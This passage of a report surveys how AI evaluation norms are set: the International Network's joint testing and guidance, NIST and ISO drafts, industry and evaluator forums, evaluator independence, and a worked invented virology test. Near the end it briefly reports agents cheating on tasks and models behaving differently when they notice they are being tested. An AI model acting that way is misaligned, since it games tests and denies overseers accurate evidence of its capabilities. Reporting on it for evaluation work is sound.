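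The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, every member except the United States. The Australian list for the second exercise omits it too. The United States, whose draft did most to shape the written guidance, therefore appears to have stayed out of two of the three exercises.

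The July guidance's rule on comparability suits this kind of joint work. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model the same prompt. Suppose two institutes want to know which of two models is better at finding software flaws, and one model does well only with detailed instructions. A single short prompt would underrate that model, so each model should get instructions that suit it. Grading should stay the same for both, because the LLaMA scores showed how much grading rules alone can change a result. If evaluators want to know how models respond to one particular prompt, they should keep the prompt the same too.

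These exercises involved government testers, who had strong reasons to cooperate and could debug their code together. The exercises are therefore not evidence that scores published by two rival companies can be compared.

### The American drafts

CAISI drew on its experience testing models with leading US developers, and on research at NIST and elsewhere, to write AI 800-2. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted public comments by email until 31 March. Among other things, CAISI asked which practices were established and which were only emerging. CAISI decides what to change, and the final guidance will be voluntary.

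Some commenters wanted a broader document. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined 17 other civil society organisations in asking NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. Commenters from Princeton University argued that evaluators should treat a model's reliability, as well as its accuracy, as a main objective.

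CAISI said that it did not plan to publish the comments, although the law might require it to disclose them. Groups can publish their own, as these did, but outsiders cannot see the full set or check which objections CAISI rejected. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the Network's July guidance still linked to the initial draft. In August NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. Comments on it closed on 6 October.

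NIST is also drafting text that it intends to hand over to others. It started this "zero drafts" project in March 2025 because the people it consulted wanted standards quickly but also wanted a much wider range of people to help write them, which usually takes longer. NIST chooses a topic after public input, releases an outline, collects comments, and then writes and revises a full draft. Submissions become part of the public record.

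The draft on testing will next go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and SC 42 accepts it as a project, experts from other countries can rewrite it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) says that the agency will then have no more influence than a typical contributor.

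The outline describes a high-level framework that would define terms and help organisations choose a suitable approach. It leaves specific methods to an appendix because the field is changing too fast to standardise them. This seems to conflict with NIST's 2026 slides, which list testing methods and metrics among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them. General wording is easier to agree on, as the Evals Consensus votes also suggest, and it stays current for longer. But two developers could both follow a general framework and still run tests whose results nobody can compare.

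The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that several major AI developers launched, asked for more detail on general-purpose models, the kind of product those developers make. Its comment contrasts these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program's inputs and outputs are tightly limited, so an evaluator can say in advance what to test, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore proposed separate guidance on general-purpose models in an appendix and recommended its own technical reports as a source. It also wanted the standard to distinguish models from the finished systems built on them, an issue the Network later listed among its open questions.

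The Forum's members know more than almost anyone about testing these models, and its X-ray argument is sound. But a standard based on its reports would give official standing to what the companies already do. The Forum's comment also asked for guidance on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of other tools people already have. This is sensible to measure, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes rival AI models already on the market, each new release may seem to add little even as the total danger grows.

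As of 30 July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline. A companion draft on documenting models and datasets had reached full text and was open for comment, so the zero-draft procedure alone doesn't explain the testing draft's slower progress.

### The ISO route

SC 42 already has a series of documents on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes a general overview from November 2025, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025). Part 8 covers language models that generate text from written prompts. It includes both benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful or faulty behaviour. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says that Singapore proposed Part 8. SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts.

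BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The proposal says that methods are fragmented and that model developers themselves are increasingly asking for a standard. It cites the Network's first two joint exercises as examples of how institutes combine several kinds of test. The institutes' practice can therefore influence a formal standard, even though the Network has no vote in SC 42. Members of the public comment through a national body such as BSI, which then represents its country.

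Part 8 of ISO/IEC TS 42119 will set out which concerns an assessment has to address, but no figures such as a minimum number of prompts. An evaluator could therefore satisfy it with a test too small to distinguish between two models. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development and may later follow with a full international standard. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* dates the start of the project to September 2025. ISO lists the project at stage 20.00 (publication is stage 60) and says a working group has prepared a draft.

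### Who should convene the work?

All four texts are voluntary, but the procedures differ in who has a say and how long they take.

| Text | Who drafts | Who can comment | Who decides | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Member institutes, led by the UK | Industry and civil society, at meetings | Network members | Finished about seven months after San Diego |
| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI | Anyone, for 60 days | CAISI | Draft in January 2026, apparently no final version |
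| NIST zero draft on testing | NIST | Anyone, in several rounds | NIST, then INCITS/AI and SC 42 | Project began in March 2025, only an outline by July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Experts in a working group | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies in SC 42 | Began in September 2025, still at an early stage |

The institutes produced guidance the fastest, and they run tests themselves. Their claim to legitimacy is weaker, because ten members wrote guidance for evaluators everywhere and outsiders had no formal say. Their independence is also open to question. CAISI has said it will use the Network to advocate for US interests, and it depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. That dependence gives it a reason to avoid recommendations that developers would resent, although nothing in the public record shows that this changed the guidance.

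Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose that a standing group of experts inside the bodies that the EU's AI Act created should write evaluation standards. They chose the EU because it was then the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models. The group would update its standards regularly, for example every twelve months, because they argue that standards that never change could do more harm than having none. It would also approve third-party evaluators and audit the tests that developers and regulators run.

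The task force's independence would depend on where the EU placed it. Members attached to the Act's scientific panel would have to be independent of industry, while the Act's advisory forum would let industry experts join. Keeping industry out would make recruitment harder, and Paskov and colleagues already worry that a public body could not match company salaries. They also warn of slow procedures, capture by the companies and a false sense of security, since it would be hard to tell whether the standards were working. Another weakness is that auditors who also write the standards may be slow to admit that a standard is wrong.

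Rishi Bommasani would rather have scientists lead, and argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that consensus needs a process open to the relevant experts and a result free from outside pressure. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and the paper gives two examples of questions they might settle, one of which is which evaluations to trust. The paper rejects the international AI summits as a venue because their politics shift. The US vice president spoke about the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, and her successor said at the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The same objection applies to the Network, which dropped "safety" from its name about 13 months after its founding.

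The paper's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who work towards agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. The experts report how uncertain each finding is and can record dissent. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto wording that misstates the science. This process protects independence better than any of the four procedures above, but a full report appears only about every five years, which is far too slow for AI. Bommasani suggests a year-round working group, with surveys and debates at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS relies heavily on AI companies for funding, but Bommasani expects conflict-of-interest rules to contain this problem.

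A conference can judge whether a test is valid, but it can't make anyone use it. A task force with legal backing could require good tests, but only in Europe and only if it could hire people who understand them. The institutes can't compel anyone either, but they already have a finished text and the staff to revise it, so they are best placed to lead for now, provided they open up the process. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* likewise recommends coordinating existing efforts and taking input from industry, governments, academia and civil society. The Network could publish its next draft for comment and record who objected to what, as the IPCC does. A comment period as long as NIST's would have added about two months to the seven that the first document took.

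## How do companies, outside evaluators and researchers set norms among themselves?

Private groups can write norms without waiting for a government or a standards committee. AI developers write them through the Frontier Model Forum, outside evaluators through the AI Evaluator Forum, and academics and engineers through an open coalition called EvalEval. None of these groups can make anyone follow its advice, and each covers some parts of an evaluation more fully than others.

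### What the developers agree on

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their aims included enabling independent, standardised evaluations of capabilities and safety, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In 2024 the Forum interviewed safety experts at its member firms and held workshops with them. It used these to write *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the first in a series that was to include the views of outside researchers "where possible".

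The brief makes six recommendations. Evaluators should consult specialists in the risk they are testing for, test both the bare model and the finished product with its safeguards, and try several wordings of each request. They should cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary use, and publish some of their test questions but keep the rest private. They should also consider measuring marginal risk, for example by checking how much more a model reveals about making explosives than a search engine does.

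All this advice is sensible, but so loose that almost any serious developer could claim to follow it. A firm would meet the advice on prompts whether it tried two wordings per task or two hundred.

By August 2025 the industry body had also published four longer reports on its members' safety frameworks, the policies they use to manage extreme risks. The reports cover risk thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessments. The frameworks typically follow the same sequence. A developer tests whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own thresholds and makes the final judgment itself.

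The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes three ways to use outsiders. They can check the developer's own work. For instance, they might repeat tests in which a model fell just below a threshold, or ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can also test the model with their own methods, as the non-profit METR and the evaluator Apollo Research do. Or they can help the developer design a test that its staff lack the expertise to design alone.

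All of these count as third-party assessment, although a biologist who helps a company write its own test isn't checking the company. The report also allows a developer's own employees to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Readers who see "third-party assessment" in a model report therefore need to know what the outsiders did.

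The Frontier Model Forum's report leaves most of the important choices to each developer, including whether to bring in an outside assessor, when to do it and how deep the work should go. The Forum advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary. It wants assessors to report their results comprehensively, but doesn't say that the results should be public. It says the report describes what members do or have considered and does not prescribe a standard. The report may be so permissive because members often want different things from outside assessors.

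A single company can be more specific than its industry body. In May 2026 OpenAI published its own recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what the playbook recommends that these evaluations disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Disclosing the harness alone would have explained most of the confusion over LLaMA's scores. The playbook concerns tests by outsiders, but readers need the same facts about OpenAI's own tests.

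### What the evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test other people's models. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, founded and chairs the association. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founding members, including the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, METR and a benchmarking project at Princeton University. The association now has twelve members.

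AEF-1, a standard published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. It must also disclose whether any of its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

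In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to give these "embedded" evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Evaluators should keep editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be able to redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

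The letter says that AEF-1 has seen early adoption and links to three examples, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of them evaluators that helped found the association. It names no developer that has accepted the standard. An evaluator can adopt rules about its own conflicts of interest without anyone's consent, but it needs a developer's agreement to get access and to publish what it learns inside the company.

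Developers have accepted some similar conditions in their own words. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

Two METR reports show that Anthropic has given METR more access but kept the power to redact what it publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that predated the announcement. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out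 the next month. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason might fit the letter's exceptions for intellectual property and public safety. But the letter would limit redactions to a short list of grounds, whereas Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. So although METR got much of the access that evaluators had asked for, the public received its conclusions without most of the best evidence for them.

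Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes this point and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. That would make it harder for a company to commission a broad, inconclusive study and present it as reassurance.

### How independent are the evaluators?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has weaker conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary academic journals. He points out that the checklist covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation. It misses anyone who has just left the company, recently finished a consulting job there or is negotiating to join it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

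One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November assessment. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although a member of the evaluation team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. Readers were less well informed in the case of METR's May 2026 report, which evaluated OpenAI among others, because its checklist did not mention that one contributor had recently left OpenAI.

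Ties to a rival can bias an evaluation too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify it as an assessor. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

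The association could fix most of these gaps by adding a few questions to the checklist. Excluding everyone with recent ties would be harder, because few people can do this work and many of them learned it at AI companies. A more serious problem is that an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address that pressure. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have given METR access and tokens (free use of their models), and METR also uses these for its own research and engineering.

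Philanthropy pays for much of the field, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the association's members to a small circle of donors and staff with close links to the AI industry. These links don't show that anyone has changed a finding, but they do mean that an evaluator can be independent of a developer without being independent of the industry.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum collecting the first contributions. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but the companies together would still control the funding unless someone else awarded the grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

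### Testers whom nobody invited

Embedded evaluators work by agreement with the company. Many other researchers test models through ordinary accounts, and they risk a ban or a lawsuit if the company decides they have broken its terms of use. The campaign to protect them, which began before the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for people who test models in good faith.

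Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on the subject in October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers agreed on the need for such protections, more standard procedures and a shared vocabulary. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that people who look for flaws in ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when, but that with AI models he just wrote a paper and put it online. It often isn't clear whom to warn, since a flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on it. Another speaker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that the law needs to explicitly cover research into problems such as bias and toxic output, because existing rules deal with security testing.

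A few months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside testing. The evaluators' 2026 letter supports part of this campaign by asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, but only for embedded evaluators. Its signatories say that embedding should not replace wider access for independent researchers.

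That wider access matters because testers who don't need a company's invitation don't have to worry about losing it. A safe harbour would therefore ease a pressure that a conflict-of-interest form can't remove. However, outsiders usually see only the released product, so they can't examine a model before its release or check what a company does internally.

### A common format for results

EvalEval, short for "Evaluating Evaluations", grew out of a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead its work on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. They took comments from dozens of experts and worked out the details in open online discussions. They modelled this process on the one behind Croissant, a standard for describing datasets. Because they can collect published scores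 without a developer's permission, they have more freedom than evaluators who need a developer to give them access.

According to IBM Research, each record has four blocks of information: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can add the model's answer to each question. Few people would retype old results by hand, so the team wrote programs that convert the output of three popular harnesses and several leaderboards. When IBM wrote its account, the database held about 230,000 results converted from 31 formats.

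The information on how to interpret a score matters more than it may seem. The team found that evaluators report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, in three different ways. The general formula is

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the model's total prediction error over the text (the sum of its negative log-probabilities) and N is the length of the text. Some evaluators count length in words, some in bytes and some in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. Take an invented text of 1,000 words, 1,300 tokens and 6,000 bytes on which a model's total error is 2,600. Its perplexity is about 13.5 per word, 7.4 per token and 1.5 per byte. Lower is better, so a careless reader could rank a model first merely because its developer had counted bytes. If the record gives the unit, nobody needs to make that mistake, and anyone who also has the counts can convert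 one figure into another.

Most differences, including those in LLaMA's MMLU scores, can't be converted so neatly. The database can only list these results side by side, each with the harness that produced it. Contributors can't delete a record or quietly overwrite it, so conflicting results stay visible. The team has also used the format to compare its own runs with the official records of HELM, a well-known leaderboard. Most scores matched, and the team traced the exceptions to faults in procedure.

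The coalition allows contributors to leave fields blank because a strict rule would exclude most existing results. Many records are therefore incomplete. Fewer than a quarter give the temperature setting, for example. The format does mark what is missing, and Evaluation Cards, the related project by Reuel and colleagues, shows these gaps to readers. So far, the format only partly supports tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents working together.

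The people behind the project want to reuse one another's data, and estimate that reproducing the database's results could cost up to $370,000. Developers have less reason to take part if full records make their scores look less impressive. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, still expects reporting habits to change once the community sets a new standard, and thinks small model providers would benefit most.

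### Do companies write the norms they already meet?

The Frontier Model Forum leaves it to the contract between an evaluator and a developer to settle whether the evaluator can publish findings that embarrass the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the right to publish such findings, with narrow exceptions, but it can't make developers sign contracts that grant it. EvalEval can store the findings and record who produced them, but only after they have been published.

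Developers can agree on technical advice that requires little of them, but they have not agreed on common thresholds or on what outsiders may publish. Evaluators can set their own rules on independence. An open coalition can agree on how to describe a test without agreeing on whether the test was good, which is probably why it could accommodate so many harnesses.

Critics worry that companies write norms that describe what they already do, then take credit for complying. The Frontier Model Forum's documents give some grounds for this worry, because the Forum based its 2024 brief on interviews with its members' staff and presents its 2025 report as a description of members' practice. Three months after that report, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments in almost the same words. OpenAI may have borrowed the definition, or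 the Forum may have taken it from OpenAI's existing practice, but neither would show that a norm had changed what a company does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

The usual argument for involving companies is that they will ignore norms they had no part in writing, or find them unworkable. AEF-1 is some evidence for this, since its known adopters are evaluators rather than companies. Companies also know about practical obstacles that outsiders may miss. For instance, to replicate a test exactly, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum says is often hard to arrange. A rule requiring exact replication every time would therefore fail, even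 if many academics supported it.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes avoiding the conflict of interest by having third-party auditors do the measurement instead of the companies. But auditors would still need access to the companies' models and documents, so they would depend on the companies' cooperation until a law required it.

Recent events only partly support the idea that companies ignore outsiders. Anthropic's terms for METR's access are close to what the evaluators had requested in their letter. The letter may not have caused this, because company leaders had called for embedded evaluators before the association published it. They may have wanted the credibility that outside scrutiny brings. Anthropic's terms fell furthest short of the letter on control over publication, which differs from access because giving it up could expose a company's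 secrets or failures.

The reply is therefore a good reason to consult companies about what is feasible, such as how to give an assessor secure access to an unreleased model, but not to let them decide who may publish a critical finding, since they have an obvious interest in that decision and no special expertise in it. A norm also changes conduct only if at least one company has to do something new to follow it. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief and its report on third-party assessments set no deadline for any member to change anything.

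## What do the agreed practices ask an evaluator to do?

Five documents together cover an evaluation from planning to the final report. The international network of government institutes published a short list of eight areas of consensus in February 2026 and longer guidance in July. NIST wrote its draft AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for judging a benchmark, based on a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. *PREP-Eval v1.0* divides an evaluation project into six phases, from setting goals to reviewing what went wrong.

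In the table, "yes" means that a document has a heading, practice or criterion for the step. "Partly" means that it covers the step under another heading, and a dash means that it does not cover the step.

| Step | Network, February | Network, July | NIST AI 800-2 draft | BetterBench | PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and construct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat model | Left open | Partly | – | – | – |
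| Choice of benchmark | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Elicitation | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Checks on the grader | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Logging and debugging | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| Uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sorts similar advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. It also covers studies with human participants.

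An invented case, with made-up figures, shows what the steps involve. A health ministry wants to know whether a new language model could help someone with little training solve problems when working with viruses. A study with human volunteers would answer this best but is expensive, so the ministry first hires a small testing firm to find out what the model knows.

### Deciding what to measure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the construct precisely, note what it leaves out and measure any component skills separately. For example, a careful firm would define the construct as the ability to work out, from a written description, why a standard virology procedure failed, instead of setting out to "test the model's biology". It would note that this leaves out manual skill and the ability to obtain materials. It would also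 avoid questions with photographs, because a model could fail those by misreading the image.

The firm then asks the ministry what it will do with the result. They agree that the ministry will pay for the volunteer study unless the model does clearly worse than practising virologists. France's institute recommends this kind of planning. UK AISI summarises the recommendation as knowing beforehand which results would change the next step. Without an agreed rule, an official who wanted to avoid the expense could call almost any score reassuring. Under PREP-Eval, the firm would also file its plan in a time-stamped repository, though the Evals Consensus panel did not accept public preregistration.

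A threat model, or risk model, has to describe a specific route to harm. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to guide any choice. A careful firm writes down a sequence in which someone with bad intentions and some laboratory training gets stuck when a procedure fails, has no colleague to ask, turns to the model and gets past the problem. The sequence shows that the test concerns only one of several obstacles. It also describes the relevant user, who can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

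None of the five documents requires a threat model. The Network's July guidance mentions threat models only as one kind of evidence that a benchmark is relevant. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors report the context of an evaluation, including which threat models they considered.

### Choosing and checking a benchmark

The Network advises evaluators to survey the available benchmarks, read some of the questions themselves and write down how each benchmark relates to the objective. A benchmark may measure the construct directly, measure something related to it or predict an outcome of interest. It also has to be hard enough. If the careless firm picks a famous set of university biology questions, it will learn almost nothing, because the questions test textbook recall and the benchmark is "saturated", with every recent model scoring above 95%.

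The careful firm finds 400 unpublished questions about failed virology procedures. Two virologists read a sample and correct several errors in the answer key. The questions' owner has tested 20 practising virologists, who averaged 45% with a standard error of 4 points. The Network recommends such baselines but also wants them to be statistically sound, and 20 people is a small sample.

Errors in an answer key can do more than make the average score slightly wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes removing tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark. Almost every AI agent then appeared better at predicting its own failures. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong.

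BetterBench is a more systematic check, with 14 criteria for a benchmark's design, 11 for its implementation, 18 for its documentation and 3 for its maintenance. They include whether experts in the subject took part, whether the score for random guessing is given and whether users have someone to contact about faults. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and Reuel and colleagues treat an average of 10 in any of the four stages as reasonably good.

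However, an average can hide a serious gap. A benchmark with full marks on ten design criteria and zero on the other four averages 10.7 out of 15. Those four could include defining the ability under test and explaining how the tasks relate to it, and the score has no clear meaning without them. An evaluator should require a benchmark to meet at least these two criteria, whatever its average.

### Settings and elicitation

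The protocol is the full procedure for running the test: which questions to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the answers. The Network wants evaluators to record the settings, including how much reasoning effort the model used, which company's servers it ran on and whether its safeguards were active. The server matters because the same model can have different capabilities with different providers, for example if one limits how much text it can take in. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI singles out internet access as an especially important choice, since a model might look up the answers.

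The scoring rule can matter even more than these settings. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try. Its average score is 30%. If it gets five independent tries and needs only one right answer, its expected score is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%

If at least three of the five answers must be right, the model's expected score falls to 16%. A user who can test each suggestion in a laboratory might benefit from a model that is right once in five tries. But the person in the firm's threat model can't tell which answer is right, so the firm scores single answers. A careless firm might report 83% without mentioning that the model had five tries.

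Princeton's researchers want evaluators to repeat every task, because an average score hides how consistent a model is. If a model always fails the same 30% of tasks, its users can learn to avoid those, but if it fails a different 30% each time, they can't rely on it for anything. The researchers tested 14 leading models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The Network also recommends several trials per question, but weighs the number of trials against their cost.

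The next practice is elicitation. With default settings, the model in the invented case refuses 60 of the firm's 300 final questions and gets only 99 right, or 33%. The careless firm counts the refusals as wrong answers and reports that the model is about 3 to 21 percentage points worse than the virologists, so the ministry cancels the volunteer study under the agreed rule.

The careful firm asks the developer for a version without biology safeguards, because the ministry wants to measure the model's knowledge of biology and can test the safeguards separately. The firm also clarifies the instructions and allows more reasoning. An automated grader passes 55% of the answers. Poor elicitation would therefore have led the ministry to the opposite decision.

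So that these improvements are not developed on the questions the firm will report, the Network suggests a three-way split as a starting point: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It says that failing to separate tuning from testing is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

On a benchmark as small as 400 questions, the suggested split would leave about 100 for the final score, with a standard error of about 5 points. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. The careful firm therefore uses 5 questions for exploration, 95 for tuning and 300 for the final score, which reduces the standard error to 2.9 points.

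### Checking the grader and the transcripts

The answers in this test are short explanations, so the firm uses a second language model to grade them. The Network wants people to check a representative sample of this model's grades. The careless firm tries the model on a few easy examples and then trusts it, while the careful firm has two virologists grade a random 100 of the 300 answers without seeing the model's grades.

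The grader and the virologists agree on 93 answers, which sounds reassuring. But the grader passed five answers that the virologists failed, and failed only two that they passed. Its mistakes therefore push the score up. The Network suggests several remedies, including a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses the human sample to correct the full result. In its simplest form,

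corrected score = grader's score on all answers + (human score − grader's score on the sample)

The grader passed 55% of all the answers and 55% of the sample, while the virologists passed 52% of the sample. The corrected score is therefore 55 + (52 − 55) = 52%. The standard error rises from 2.9 to about 3.6 points, because the correction depends on only 100 answers.

Evaluators should also keep complete logs of what the model and the grader received and produced, with the model version, the code version and the purpose of each run. A firm that saves only the final percentage can't investigate when someone questions the result. UK AISI lists checks of this kind among the consensus areas, even for evaluators with few resources.

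The Network recommends running a small trial before the full test and reading transcripts of failures and odd results. In its trial run, the careful firm finds that its software cuts off long answers. The careless firm never reads a transcript, so it mistakes its cut-off answers for gaps in the model's knowledge.

Transcripts can also expose cheating, which matters most for agents because they can use their tools to get round a task. CAISI built a program to search its past transcripts for cheating and found examples. A model may also behave differently if it notices signs that it is being tested. When a model says it thinks it is being tested, evaluators should report this, but the Network warns that a model may notice without saying so.

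One piece of the July advice doesn't work as written. The Network tells evaluators to use the exploratory questions to check that a model's results roughly match published scores, which could reveal that a provider is running a faulty version. With five questions, the only possible scores are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Scores that coarse might expose a completely broken model, but not one whose score has dropped by ten points. The tuning questions are better suited to detecting smaller faults.

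### From a score to a claim

The model scored 52% and the virologists 45%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.6² + 4²), or about 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points in the virologists' favour to 18 in the model's. The model may be better than the experts, but the test doesn't prove it. The model isn't clearly worse either, so the ministry goes ahead with the volunteer study.

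Most of the guidance asks for intervals like this one. ISED illustrates the point with two scores whose intervals overlap, but overlap is only a rough test of whether the scores differ. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 3 points, their intervals overlap until the scores are almost 12 points apart, though a gap of just over 8 points is statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore calculate the interval for the difference between the scores.

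The careful firm reports both scores and the interval, and explains that the test covers written troubleshooting, not laboratory work. It doesn't simply announce that the model "outperforms virologists". NIST's draft includes a practice on qualifying claims in this way. The February consensus adds that evaluators should make their main findings understandable to non-specialists and describe each evaluation separately. Otherwise, a developer could average five biology tests and hide one alarming result among four harmless ones.

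Staufer and colleagues would have the firm add its expertise, how the ministry chose it, who paid, what access it had and whether anyone reviewed the work. They also want evaluators to say what would make a result obsolete, so the firm states that its score will no longer apply if the developer gives the model substantial further training. Finally, under PREP-Eval, the firm lists and explains every departure from its original plan, so that readers can see whether it changed the rules after seeing the results.

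### Does every evaluation need a risk model?

The February list ended with five questions that the institutes and industry had not settled. One was whether evaluators should use risk models. UK AISI says that, at their best, risk models tie a test to a concrete scenario instead of an abstract ability. The virology case supports this, because the threat model affected both the construct and the scoring rule. But participants in the Network's talks pointed out that many evaluations don't measure risk. For example, a company doesn't need a risk model to test which model writes better summaries.

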